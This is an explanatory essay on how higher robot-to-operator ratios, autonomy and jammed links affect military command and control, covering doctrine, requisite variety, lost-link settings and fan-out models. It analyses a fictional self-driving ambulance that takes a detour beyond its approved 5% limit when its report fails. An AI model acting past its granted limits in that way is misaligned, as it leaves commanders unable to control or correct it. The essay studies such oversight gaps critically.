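# How more robots per person and greater autonomy affect military command and control

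## What is meant by the robot-to-human ratio, autonomy, and command and control

Armed forces use uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea to watch an enemy, carry supplies, dispose of explosives and attack. People direct most of these vehicles from a distance. Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and communications through which a commander directs a force. Robots make up a growing share of what commanders direct. Ukraine's forces used up about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre.

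Even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it flies a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026). Armed forces have wanted one person to direct many machines instead for at least twenty years. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, introduced a NATO group's work on the problem with the example of going from three operators for one vehicle to one operator for three. Morton (2012), in *HRI Literature Review*, found researchers still trying to make the same change.

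Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that a higher ratio of robots to people, more autonomy and the delegation of complex actions together give robots much greater freedom under the stress of war. People use almost every term in that claim in competing ways, including the robot-to-human ratio.

### Counting robots and people

The robot-to-human ratio is the number of robots in operation divided by the number of operators, the people who give the robots tasks and watch over them. The ratio is 5 when one operator directs five drones, and one third when three operators share a single drone.

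Some writers invert the ratio. Draper and colleagues use an operator/vehicle ratio, so for them the move from three operators per vehicle to three vehicles per operator is a reduction, although it raises the robot-to-human ratio ninefold. In civil aviation, Ljungren and McLaughlin write m:N, where m is the number of human flight crew and N the number of uncrewed aircraft. This notation is useful because it shows both numbers. The ratio is 5 both for one person with five aircraft and for two people with ten, but only the two people can cover for each other.

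The bigger problem is deciding which people to count. Richard Drake, a guest author, wrote in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026) that most of Ukraine's cheap drones have one operator each, that several operators per system is typical elsewhere, and that older types can need 150 to 200 people each when maintenance, piloting and targeting crews are counted. He gives no source for the 150 to 200, so it is best treated as a rough order of magnitude, and it presumably includes more than one shift, since he is describing sustained operations. An officer in Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* described the basic Ukrainian team as three people: pilot, spotter and technician. A crew in Euromaidan Press' *Two targets and ammo with one drone* had four: pilot, navigator, technician and sapper (a soldier who works with explosives). One, three, four and "up to six" can all be accurate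 for the same war because the writers are counting different people.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Five crews like the real four-person crew each fly a single drone, and the pilot and navigator count as the people who direct it. New software then takes over flying the routes, so one pilot and one navigator can direct all five drones.

| Arrangement | Drones | Pilots and navigators | Technicians and sappers | Ratio, directing staff only | Ratio, whole crew |
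|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate crews | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One pilot and one navigator for all five drones | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| The same, with one technician and one sapper for all five | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

With the new software, the ratio of drones to the staff directing them rises fivefold, but the ratio of drones to the whole crew rises by only two thirds because somebody still has to repair and arm each drone. To raise the crew ratio further, the unit also has to reorganise its ground work, for instance by spacing out launches so that one technician can serve every drone in turn. Automating ground work can add staff. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis drone brigade, warned in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) that this happens when the launch of interceptor drones from ground robots is automated.

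Any promise to save manpower therefore has to rest on the whole-crew figure. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) makes such a promise when it says that robots will let a force add mass that depends less and less on how many people it has. Concerns about whether anyone is watching the robot rest on the figure for directing staff. Hepworth and colleagues do not say whom they count, but their argument only makes sense if they mean the people directing the robots.

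### Command and control

Command and control are different things. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), the official doctrine on which Hepworth and colleagues build, defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates through rank or assignment. Its five elements are responsibility (the duty to complete the mission lawfully and look after the people doing it), authority (the right and power to give orders), accountability (answering for the outcome), decision-making and leadership.

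Accountability is the most demanding of these because it holds regardless of the commander's own knowledge, contribution or fault. The doctrine's example is a 2017 US raid in Yemen in which a serviceman died, an aircraft was lost and there were between four and twelve civilian casualties. The head of US Central Command testified publicly that he was responsible for all of it.

Control is narrower than command. It is authority over part of what subordinates do, used to see that they carry out orders. In practice it is a loop in which the commander gives direction and the staff compare incoming reports with the plan and adjust. Boundaries on a map, checkpoints and standard procedures are control measures. For a drone, command covers deciding to send it, accepting the risk and being answerable for the result, while control covers steering it, setting the boundaries of its search area and watching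 its telemetry.

Delegation means assigning a decision to a subordinate, or to a robot, within stated limits. Under the Australian doctrine, a commander can delegate authority freely but stays accountable for the results.

How much a commander delegates depends on style and circumstance. Under prescriptive command, the superior makes the decisions, issues detailed orders and expects strict compliance. Under mission command, the superior states the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the method. These are two ends of a range, and real commanders mix them. Before the attack on Hamel in 1918, the Australian general John Monash wanted tanks to lead, but he deferred to his subordinates, who wanted infantry to lead behind an artillery barrage. Once the fighting began, he insisted that everyone follow one plan without departing from it, and his troops took the position in 93 minutes.

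Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. The orders that go with it specify what to achieve and leave open how. Hepworth and colleagues give a fictional example in which a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a self-driving ground vehicle. The purpose is to save the soldier's life and the end state is a patient in surgery. Slightly reworded, the order runs:

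> Take the partly covered route. Put concealment before speed. If your risk of detection rises above the normal limit, report at once. If leaving the route adds more than 5% to the journey time, tell me and recommend what to do.

A prescriptive order for the same trip would specify every turn and speed. This order is still partly prescriptive, because the commander chose the route from three that the vehicle offered.

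The Australian Defence Force tells its commanders to assume that communications will fail, and mission command is partly a way to deal with that. A subordinate who cannot reach the commander should depart from the plan if necessary and report as soon as possible afterwards. When in doubt, the subordinate should act, as long as the action stays within the commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend most of mission command to machines, but not the mutual trust it assumes between people.

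### Autonomy, one function at a time

Autonomy is a robot's ability to carry out a given function without a person's input. The same robot can have high autonomy in one function and none in another. In a 2015 survey for the U.S. Army War College, Jeffrey Caton gave the example of an aircraft that flies on autopilot while its operator steers a sensor by remote control. No single level of autonomy usefully describes that aircraft, so it is better to assess each function separately. For a weapon, the main functions are moving, searching, selecting a target and attacking.

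Ukrainian firms divide these tasks between the operator and the machine in different ways. Euromaidan Press described two examples. With a module from Sine Engineering, a reconnaissance drone flies itself to an observation point, works there for 30 to 40 minutes and flies home, while the pilot only turns the camera. An interceptor module from The Fourth Law scans the sky and marks an incoming attack drone so that the pilot knows where to fly. With Swarmer's system, The Straits Times reported, the operator finds the target with a scout drone, and bomber drones then attack it automatically.

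For any one function, the relationship between human and robot takes one of three forms. The human is "in the loop" if they must approve each action the robot proposes before the robot takes it. The human is "on the loop" if the robot can act without approval while they supervise and can stop it. The human is "out of the loop" if no one has a role once the system is launched.

A supervisor's veto works only if the supervisor can see what is happening, has time to understand it and can get a message through. Draper and colleagues noted in 2006 that when the data link is disrupted, the operator can neither notice an unexpected situation nor react to it. A system designed to be supervised then runs unsupervised until the link recovers. Under the 2023 version of the US directive, which Hepworth and colleagues cite, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets without further intervention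 by an operator". A weapon can meet that definition even while a person is supervising it, and the earlier version of the directive, which Caton discusses, treated human-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon.

A robot's capacity to attack is also different from its permission to attack. A robot may have the autonomy to pick out and hit a target without having been delegated the attack, and so be under orders to wait. Draper and colleagues describe such an aircraft, which has enough autonomy to keep working through jamming but may use force only when a human operator authorises it.

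### Ratio and autonomy vary separately

The robot-to-human ratio and the robots' autonomy often increase together, but each can change without the other.

Ordinary first-person-view drones have a low robot-to-human ratio and little autonomy. A pilot wearing goggles sees through the drone's camera and flies one drone at a time by hand.

Autonomy can increase without changing the ratio of robots to humans. Molloy describes how jamming led drone makers to add autonomous guidance for the last part of the flight, so that a drone can finish its attack after losing the signal. That change does not by itself reduce the number of pilots. The UK Ministry of Defence explains more generally that a more automated machine needs less remote control and therefore less bandwidth, so it works better where the airwaves are crowded or under attack. The fictional ambulance vehicle is the extreme case, with one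 commander and one highly autonomous robot.

The ratio can also rise with little autonomy in the attack itself. Ukraine's Lasar's Group assigns up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot. The targets lie 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction, and route-planning software handles the transit. The pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes and lines up the strike himself, which works only if the bombers arrive one after another. The system has high autonomy in movement and low autonomy in attack, a difference that a single autonomy score would hide.

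Swarms have both a high robot-to-human ratio and high autonomy. A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another and are assigned tasks as a group. Swarmer's first reported combat success involved only one operator, one scout and two bombers, though the company says it has tested groups of up to 25. In American trials, one person has supervised 100 ground and air robots, according to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

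### Degrees of freedom, granted and effective

A robot's degrees of freedom are the actions it can choose among without a person's approval. (In mechanics, the phrase means the independent ways a body can move.) They can be measured by what orders and software deliberately allow (granted degrees of freedom) or by what the robot actually decides while no person is able to intervene (effective degrees of freedom), and the two measures can give very different results.

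The ambulance example shows the gap. Dust from a dry track makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3% to the journey. This is within the 5% limit, so the vehicle informs the commander without asking for approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's report of this fails to get through, and it takes the detour without approval. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle has already completed part of the detour.

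The order allowed the vehicle 5%, but it used 7%. The commander had given no instruction for a failed message. The vehicle switched to a failsafe mode that relaxed its limits, so the engineers may have authorised the excess months earlier. Hepworth and colleagues present the episode as mission command working as it should. A more critical reader would say that the vehicle broke the only firm limit in its orders and that the commander's approval made no difference.

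Conversely, a vehicle with broad orders has little effective freedom if the link is good and the commander is watching closely, because he can step in at any moment. Effective freedom can grow even with a perfect link if the commander is busy. While the Lasar's Group pilot is lining up one bomber's strike, he can hardly supervise the other four.

An operational stressor is any condition of military operations that degrades the people, the robots or the links between them. Hepworth and colleagues group these stressors into physical, psychological and social factors. Physical factors are terrain, weather, injuries, and malfunctions of both robots and humans. Psychological factors are mental stress, impaired senses, involuntary changes in body and mind, and the rate at which people use up their attention and capacity for thought. Social factors are relationships among people and between people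 and machines. These stressors can lead, for example, to a team leader dying, a subordinate losing touch with the team's purpose, or a soldier having to look after more and more robots.

Most of that list reasonably concerns people, since a tired or frightened operator supervises badly. It omits jamming, though Hepworth and colleagues discuss interference elsewhere in the chapter as an enemy's deliberate attempt to break the command system. For robots that depend on a radio link, jamming is probably the most important stressor, because it can remove the operator's view of the robot and the means of stopping it at once.

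## Why fewer people per robot leaves more to the robot

Hepworth and colleagues claim in one sentence of their introduction that a higher or "imbalanced" ratio of robots to people, more autonomy and the delegation of complex actions "afford these capabilities substantially greater degrees of freedom" under extreme and unpredictable stress. They cite no source for this and report no experiment, simulation or field data that would test it. The chapter mainly proposes how people should command such machines. Its one worked example has one commander and one vehicle, so it cannot show what a higher ratio does.

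The claim is plausible all the same, and it is possible to rebuild the argument that it seems to rest on.

### The argument step by step

A person has only so much attention. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, imagine an infantry platoon that clears a building and moves on, leaving three to five small robots and five to ten sensors to guard it in place of a squad. The soldier who directs the robots has probably gone with the platoon and is still fighting, so the robots get whatever attention he can spare. Experiments that Young and Kott review pointed to the need for a "Robotic NCO", a soldier trained to look after the robots, which uses up some of the manpower they save.

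The more robots an operator directs, the less attention each one gets. An operator who does nothing else for an hour can give one robot 60 minutes, five robots 12 minutes each, or twenty robots 3 minutes each. The real figures are lower because switching between robots takes time, and formal models of fan-out (the number of robots one operator can direct acceptably) refine this estimate. Less attention matters when a robot has to make a choice, but not while it is crossing an empty field.

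If nobody is paying attention when a robot faces a choice, either its software chooses or the robot stops. The people who wrote the software shaped that choice months earlier, but without knowing about the particular situation. Caton's survey for the U.S. Army War College treats autonomy as a relationship between a system and its operator. On that view, a robot can become more autonomous when its operator takes on nine others, even if the robot itself doesn't change.

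Stress makes this worse because robots need help more often and the operator is less able to give it. Suppose an operator can deal with one robot's problem at a time, and each robot needs help in 5% of minutes when things are quiet and 20% under fire. These percentages are invented, but they show how quickly the problem grows.

| Robots per operator | Chance that two or more need help in the same minute, quiet | Same, under fire |
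|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 5 | 2% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 62% |
| 20 | 26% | 93% |

An operator with twenty robots on a quiet day is as likely to face two problems at once as an operator with five robots under fire. The table's numbers also hold only if the robots get into trouble independently. A jammer or an artillery barrage affects every robot in the area at once, so simultaneous trouble is probably more common in war than the table shows.

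The link to the robot may fail at the same time. Young and Kott call communications in towns and mountains highly unreliable and conclude that small robots there must be able to act alone if later messages don't arrive. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, nearly all drones still need a person for flight control, navigation, cameras and the final approach to a target, and jamming attacks the connection between the drone and that person.

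Together, these steps support a cautious version of the claim, which is that a robot's effective degrees of freedom can exceed its granted ones but need not. How often they do depends on how the designers and the commander prepared for times when nobody answers the robot.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (W. Ross Ashby, 1956) gives a mathematical reason to expect a controller to run out of responses. Ashby proved that, roughly, a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to counter in order to hold a situation steady. He called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

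Ashby's proof uses a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the source of disturbance, picks a row. The other, the controller, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome, and the controller wants the same outcome every time. No column contains the same outcome twice, so no single response can produce the desired outcome for two different disturbances.

Suppose there are nine rows and three columns. The controller can get the desired outcome in the first three rows by using a different column for each. In the fourth row it has to reuse a column that has already supplied the desired outcome once, so it gets a different outcome. Over all nine rows there must be at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different outcomes. If only one of them is acceptable, the controller will sometimes fail, however clever it is. Measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the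 variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

Ashby stressed that this is a fact about tables and does not depend on experiments, so no new invention can overturn it. However, the assumption that a real problem resembles the table may be wrong.

To apply this to robots, suppose each robot can run into any of nine situations, each calling for its own order. An operator with nine orders can handle every situation one robot meets. A second robot brings the number of combined situations to 9 × 9 = 81, and the operator can still handle them all if he has time to give both robots orders. If he has time to order only one, the other carries out its default, which suits one situation out of nine. He then has 17 combined responses, which are nine orders for the first robot plus nine for the second, minus one because both lists include the case where each robot does its default. At most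 17 of the 81 combinations can therefore turn out right for both robots. With five robots and time for only one order, the maximum is 41 out of 59,049.

Each added robot multiplies the number of possible situations, while the number of orders one busy person can give grows only by addition. The figure of 59,049 combinations looks more alarming than it should, because most of them have several robots in trouble at once, which is rare on a quiet day but common under fire.

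*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), extends the idea of requisite variety to cover how often a controller can intervene, as well as how powerfully. The robot-to-human ratio affects how often. An operator who goes from one robot to ten can still give all the same orders, but can give them to each robot far less often.

The law also applies to the communications link. A controller cannot regulate more than it can communicate. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* illustrates this with an exercise in which a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. (The online edition prints "106 bits", almost certainly 10⁶ with the superscript lost.) Ten signallers bring him intelligence, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, under 6% of the 10 million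 he would need. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. Greater skill at headquarters cannot close that gap, so any response to the rest has to come from his subordinates acting on their own. When a drone is jammed, its operator's channel has zero capacity, so any response has to come from the drone itself.

Some recent writers take the law too far. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing software agents in business, expresses it as an inequality in which human variety, multiplied by an amplification factor for tools and organisation, must at least equal the variety of the agents. Without such amplification, according to the paper, human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". The framework would require every organisation to calculate the peak variety of its agents and refuse to deploy them if that exceeds the amplified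 human variety. It is hard to see how an army could calculate this, because nobody has a list of everything a robot might do in a battle, and much of what it might do makes no difference to anyone.

That second problem is a known limit of the law. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) points out that Ashby's proof assumes every distinct state of the environment needs its own response, whereas a large system can ignore microscopic differences. The Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can do only two things, move randomly more or move randomly less, and still finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

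Ashby also allowed for a response that deals with several disturbances. If each response deals with three, then three responses can hold nine disturbances to a single outcome, because 9 ÷ (3 × 3) = 1. Good autonomy works this way. If a vehicle can steer around a rock, a ditch and a fallen branch by itself, the operator can respond to all three by letting it drive on. So the law does not rule out one person directing a hundred robots, but the variety that the person can't handle has to be taken up by the robots' software, by an easy environment, which is rare in war, or by a willingness to live with some bad outcomes.

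### Did the ambulance obey its orders?

The fictional evacuation in Hepworth and colleagues' chapter illustrates how software can act when it has discretion. Anti-aircraft threats have ruled out a helicopter, so the wounded soldier travels in the self-driving vehicle described earlier. The vehicle needs a 7% detour around a fallen tree, which exceeds its 5% limit, and it cannot get its report through. It then sends a second message saying it is in a communications dead zone and is "executing immediately", and proceeds.

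Whether the vehicle obeyed depends on how one reads the order "notify me with a recommendation". Read literally, the order required the vehicle to message the commander but not to wait for an answer. The vehicle did its best to send a message, but the message never arrived, so the commander was not notified. Hepworth and colleagues read the order more strictly. They describe the vehicle as seeking guidance "for actions beyond the approved envelope" and call the detour "originally unapproved". On their reading, the vehicle exceeded its authority. A third reading looks to the commander's intent, which was to save the soldier's life, stay hidden and avoid delay. The tree made some delay unavoidable, and the vehicle kept to the other two aims. Australian doctrine would expect a human subordinate in the same position to act and report later.

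It is probably fairest to say that the vehicle served the order's purpose but broke its limit, and that the order was badly written. One more sentence would have fixed the order and permitted what the vehicle did: "If you cannot reach me, you may take a detour of up to 10%; beyond that, wait two minutes and try again."

Even the 5% limit leaves it unclear which delays count. The vehicle had already slowed down to avoid raising dust, which delayed it by 2 to 3%. Hepworth and colleagues do not say whether the 7% includes this. If it does not, the total delay is 9 to 10%, about double the limit. The order refers to deviations from the planned route, so perhaps slowing down does not count. A human driver would probably guess what the commander meant, but a designer has to decide in advance which delays the vehicle should count.

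If the planned journey takes 40 minutes, the limit is 2 minutes and the detour adds 2 minutes 48 seconds, which is 48 seconds over. Waiting longer than that for permission would have delayed the patient more than the excess did. Consulting the commander was worth the wait only if he knew something the vehicle did not, such as that enemy troops had moved onto the detour. In the story he knew nothing of the kind. If enemy troops had been there, the vehicle, reasoning in the same way from the same information, would have driven the casualty into an ambush, and few people would describe that as mission command working well. The commander's approval after the fact is therefore a poor test of whether the vehicle decided properly.

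Hepworth and colleagues draw stronger conclusions from the story than it can support, because they wrote it themselves, including its happy ending. They use it to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines, changing four of the six from "yes and no" to "yes", including understanding and disciplined initiative. They also maintain that the commander could observe the vehicle's decisions throughout, but he could not at the one moment when he might have wanted to change one.

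The vehicle's extra freedom in this story comes from delegation and a broken link, but a higher ratio of vehicles to people could have the same effect. If the commander had ten vehicles and a firefight to manage, the request for a detour might arrive instantly but go unread for three minutes.

### What a robot does when the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a robot will do if it loses contact. The main options for this lost-link behaviour are to stop, return, wait or continue.

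Stopping when contact is lost leaves the least to the robot. *Data Comets* (2020), which presents a tool for analysing drone flight logs, describes a user who complained that his drone landed as soon as it lost radio control instead of finishing its programmed mission. The log showed that the drone had no stored mission and was flying only on the pilot's manual commands, so it landed as designed when these stopped. Landing is reasonable over a field at home, but over enemy territory it hands the drone to the enemy. In the safety design in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), an aircraft takes the most drastic form of stopping, cutting its engines and opening a parachute, only if it can neither keep flying nor land safely. If its only problem is a lasting loss of communications, it flies back to base.

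Returning home saves the robot but abandons the task, and it works only if the robot can still navigate. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) reports that, in a search of online discussions, the return-to-home setting was the most common cause of "fly-aways" (drones that leave their user and don't come back). This is weak evidence, since forum posts record what annoyed owners believed had happened. But the explanation is plausible because electromagnetic interference can disrupt a drone's compass as well as its radio link, so the event that triggers the return may also leave the drone unable to tell which way it is heading.

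Waiting gives the link a chance to recover, and designers usually combine it with another action. In Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024), a manually controlled X10 drone stops and hovers when it loses contact, while one carrying out an automated task continues. When a timer the operator has set runs out, the drone returns in the way they chose before take-off. *DesCert* (2022) describes a stricter procedure. After three seconds without a signal from the ground station, the drone flies to a preset rally point and tries for five seconds to reconnect. If it succeeds, it resumes the mission and records a strike. If it fails or reaches three strikes, it returns to its launch site and ends the mission.

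Continuing the mission after the link is lost leaves the most to the robot. The aircraft modelled in *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023) keeps following the last objectives it received until it lands or the link comes back. This is the only option that completes the mission, but also the only one that can carry out an order the commander has since tried to cancel.

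| Behaviour | What is left to the robot | Main cost | In the fictional evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Where and how to halt or land | The robot may be lost or captured | The casualty lies in the woods without surgery |
| Return | The way back | The task fails, and navigation has to work | The casualty goes back to the battle |
| Wait | Very little until the timer runs out | Time, energy and exposure to the enemy | Every minute delays urgent surgery |
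| Continue | Everything that the task involves | Orders may be out of date and nobody can cancel them | The casualty probably reaches surgery, perhaps past a danger known only to the commander |

Continuing is the best choice for the ambulance, but it could be the worst for an armed drone on its way to a target that civilians may have entered. A mixed group of robots therefore needs different settings for different tasks, and somebody has to check them before launch. A high ratio adds to the problem, because if a jammer cuts off twenty drones with the same setting, they all land, or head for the same home point, at about the same time, and their single operator has to sort out the result.

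### Three objections

One can object that a higher ratio by itself only leaves robots idle, without giving them more freedom. An operator with twenty remote-controlled drones will fly one while nineteen sit on the ground. Even robots sold as autonomous may decide little for themselves. According to the Modern War Institute, the autonomous systems now in service follow a rigid mission plan and cannot change their tasks unless a person tells them to.

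This is correct, so having more robots per person does not by itself give the robots more freedom. The best reply is that armed forces raise the ratio because they want more robots doing useful things, and the only way to get that without more operators is to let the robots decide more. The ratio therefore increases freedom indirectly, by creating a demand for autonomy. This depends on how armed forces behave, though, since a force could instead hire more operators or use its robots one after another. Idleness can also do harm. If a supply vehicle stops on a narrow road because nobody is free to help it, everything behind it stops too.

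A second objection is that software limits can hold when human supervision fails, because a vehicle with a boundary in its code does not need a person to keep it inside. An article from the Modern War Institute on degraded links argues that permissions should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". A robot would lose a permission as soon as it lost the evidence supporting it, and would have to build up fresh evidence to regain it. The fictional ambulance's limits instead loosen when it loses contact.

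This objection is the most damaging to the claim. If the limits are firm, a robot out of contact can have less freedom than it had under supervision, and neither stress nor a high ratio of robots to people changes that. A defender of the claim can reply that a limit is only as good as the robot's ability to tell when it has reached it. *DesCert* describes a drone that loses GPS for more than a few seconds and falls back on inertial sensors. Its estimate of its own position then drifts, and so does any geographical boundary it is meant to keep to. A limit such as "do not fire near civilians" is harder still, because the robot has to recognise civilians. Tight limits can also stop a robot from doing its job, as when an ambulance that may never exceed 5% stays behind the tree. After the first patient dies that way, commanders and engineers will be under pressure to loosen such limits, and each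 loosening gives the robot more freedom in the situations they understand least.

The last objection is that a robot losing contact with its commander is no different from a human subordinate doing so. Armies have faced this for centuries, and mission command encourages subordinates to use their judgement when it happens.

Being out of contact is acceptable for a lieutenant, so anyone who would forbid it for robots has to say what makes robots different. The difference is in what the commander can expect the subordinate to do. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that people's initiative within the commander's intent depends on training, cohesion, a common culture and trust. Young and Kott warn that a robot may carry out an order in a way that suits the mission but seems counterintuitive to its commander. They also describe how hard it is to pass on a simple human observation, such as that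 somebody should watch the shed at the back, to robots that have not yet mapped the building and so have no shed on their map.

Robots do have some advantages. Young and Kott note that a force can change its rules for opening fire across all of its robots much faster than it could among soldiers, at least while the links work. But twenty robots with the same software, faced with the same unfamiliar situation, are likely to all make the same mistake, with one operator to notice it, whereas twenty lieutenants out of contact will probably make different mistakes, and some will make none.

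## Mathematical models of how many robots one person can direct

Researchers estimate the fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct, from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to make its performance acceptable again. Dividing the operator's time equally among the robots gives a rougher estimate, because some robots need constant steering and others need an order every ten minutes.

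### The fan-out formula

Suppose a robot needs 30 seconds of attention and then runs well for 300 seconds. While it runs, the operator can serve ten other robots for 30 seconds each, and he gets back to the original robot just as it needs him again. He can direct eleven robots in all. The number of others is NT divided by IT, so:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same result by calculating the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. That share is IT/(IT + NT), which here is 30/330, or one eleventh, so eleven robots take up all of the operator's time. A car has almost no neglect time, so it takes up nearly all of the driver's attention, and one person can't drive two at once.

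The formula also gives the time each robot must manage alone for one person to direct a given number of robots. If each robot takes 30 seconds to serve, one person can direct 20 robots only if each can manage alone for 19 × 30 seconds, or nine and a half minutes. For 100 robots, the time rises to 49 and a half minutes. This is the clearest mathematical support for Hepworth and colleagues' claim that a higher ratio of robots to people gives robots more freedom. However, the formula gives only how long a robot is alone, not how much it has to decide in that time.

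Neglect time also depends on the task and on the level of performance considered acceptable. Olsen and Goodrich describe how a robot's effectiveness falls the longer it goes without attention. Neglect time is how long that effectiveness takes to fall to a chosen minimum, and it is shorter when the task is harder. A force can therefore raise its calculated fan-out by accepting worse performance. It can also raise it by slowing its robots down, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, though it may get less done.

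Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a slightly different formula, FO = AT/IT. Activity time (AT) is how long a robot makes useful progress after an order, until it stops or gets a new one. The two formulas are related by:

AT = O × IT + NT

Here O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working. Dividing by IT gives FO = NT/IT + O. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so O is 1 and the formula reduces to the original. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so O is 0 and the result is one lower, which is the most the variants can differ. In the example above, that means ten working robots plus one standing still while the operator attends to it.

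Olsen and Wood turned to activity time because their measurements of neglect time were too high. They had put simulated robots in random places and timed how long each ran before it got stuck. Real users did not wait that long. They saw a dead end coming and stepped in early, or they distrusted the robot and gave it only short, easy goals.

In a test of the formula, people searched simulated mazes with three types of robot that had identical controls. If the formula is right, dividing activity time by fan-out should give about the same interaction time for every type. The result was 3.06 for robots that stopped at any obstacle, 2.77 for robots that bounced off obstacles and 2.88 for robots that planned a way round, even though fan-out rose from 1.46 to 5.11. The results differed more when a smaller display forced people to scroll, at 4.48 for the simplest robots and 3.47 and 3.63 for the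 others. Fan-out for the simplest robots had dropped to 1.12, and their users had mostly stopped planning and were just steering. So the formula is least reliable when fan-out is close to 1, and jamming can push fan-out that low.

### The same sum in good conditions and bad

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used the activity-time formula to choose fleet sizes for a test of its headset display, which one person uses to supervise drones inspecting buildings. In the simulation, each drone needs the operator for three jobs.

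| Job | How often each drone needs it | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off after charging | Every 526 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Changing the route | Every 1,050 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Flying by hand after a GPS error | Every 1,050 seconds | 38 seconds |

Across all types of job, a drone needs a pilot's attention every 263 seconds, and the average job takes 24.8 seconds. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10.6 drones per pilot. Xu and colleagues call this an upper bound because real-world delays and poor video would lower it. They consider 5 to 10 drones, which their pilots handled well, a more practical range. They also exclude military missions.

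Suppose a jammer makes GPS errors ten times as frequent, so that each drone has one every 105 seconds, and nothing else changes. The average time between jobs then drops to 81 seconds, and the average job lengthens to 34 seconds because more of the jobs involve flying by hand. The fan-out falls from 10.6 to 2.4.

In the earlier example, one person could direct eleven robots. If jamming cuts their neglect time from 300 seconds to 60 and doubles the interaction time from 30 seconds to 60, the formula gives 60/60 + 1 = 2. The shorter neglect time alone would reduce the number to three, and the longer interaction time alone would reduce it to six.

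The operator still has eleven robots in the field, and the formula doesn't cover what happens to the other nine. He could look after two and abandon nine, or he could keep going round all eleven, which takes 11 × 60 = 660 seconds per round. In each round, a robot gets 60 seconds of attention, runs acceptably for another 60 and spends the remaining 540 below standard, waiting for him. On average nine robots are still waiting at any moment, and no other way of dividing his time would lower that number.

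The settings chosen before launch determine whether the nine robots stop or carry on. Any that carry on make their own decisions for nine minutes at a time. The fall from eleven to two therefore measures how many robots are unsupervised, and only some of those will be acting autonomously.

### Robots that wait their turn

The basic formula assumes that the operator reaches each robot at the moment it needs him. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time robots spend waiting (WT):

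FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A robot may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that the robot needs attention. With a neglect time of 300 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, an average wait of 30 seconds lowers the fan-out from eleven robots to six.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, each supervising four simulated aircraft on a strike mission. The average wait was 35 seconds when caused by a queue and 264 seconds when the operator failed to notice a problem. In the busier of two scenarios, unnoticed problems accounted for 72% of all waiting time. Including the waits in the formula lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software helping the operator. A predicted fan-out of eleven robots would fall to about seven with the smallest reduction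 and to fewer than four with the largest.

The 36% cut came with the most automated software, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. That software removed much of the operator's routine work, but the operator still missed some things. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The finding that unnoticed problems did more harm than queues is more believable because the gap was so large.

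The extended formula is a sensible adjustment, not a strict derivation. Waiting uses up a robot's time but not necessarily the operator's. If only the operator's time counted, he could direct any number of robots by letting them wait longer, as the man with eleven jammed robots does. Cummings and Mitchell put waiting time in the denominator because they want to count only robots that perform acceptably. They describe the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. Waits also grow with the number of robots, so a wait measured with four aircraft underestimates the wait with twenty.

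Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into watching the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the order. More robots mean more to watch and more situations to recall. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) reports that people may need up to 7 seconds to recover from an interruption. Adding 7 seconds to each 30-second interaction lowers the fan-out from eleven to about nine.

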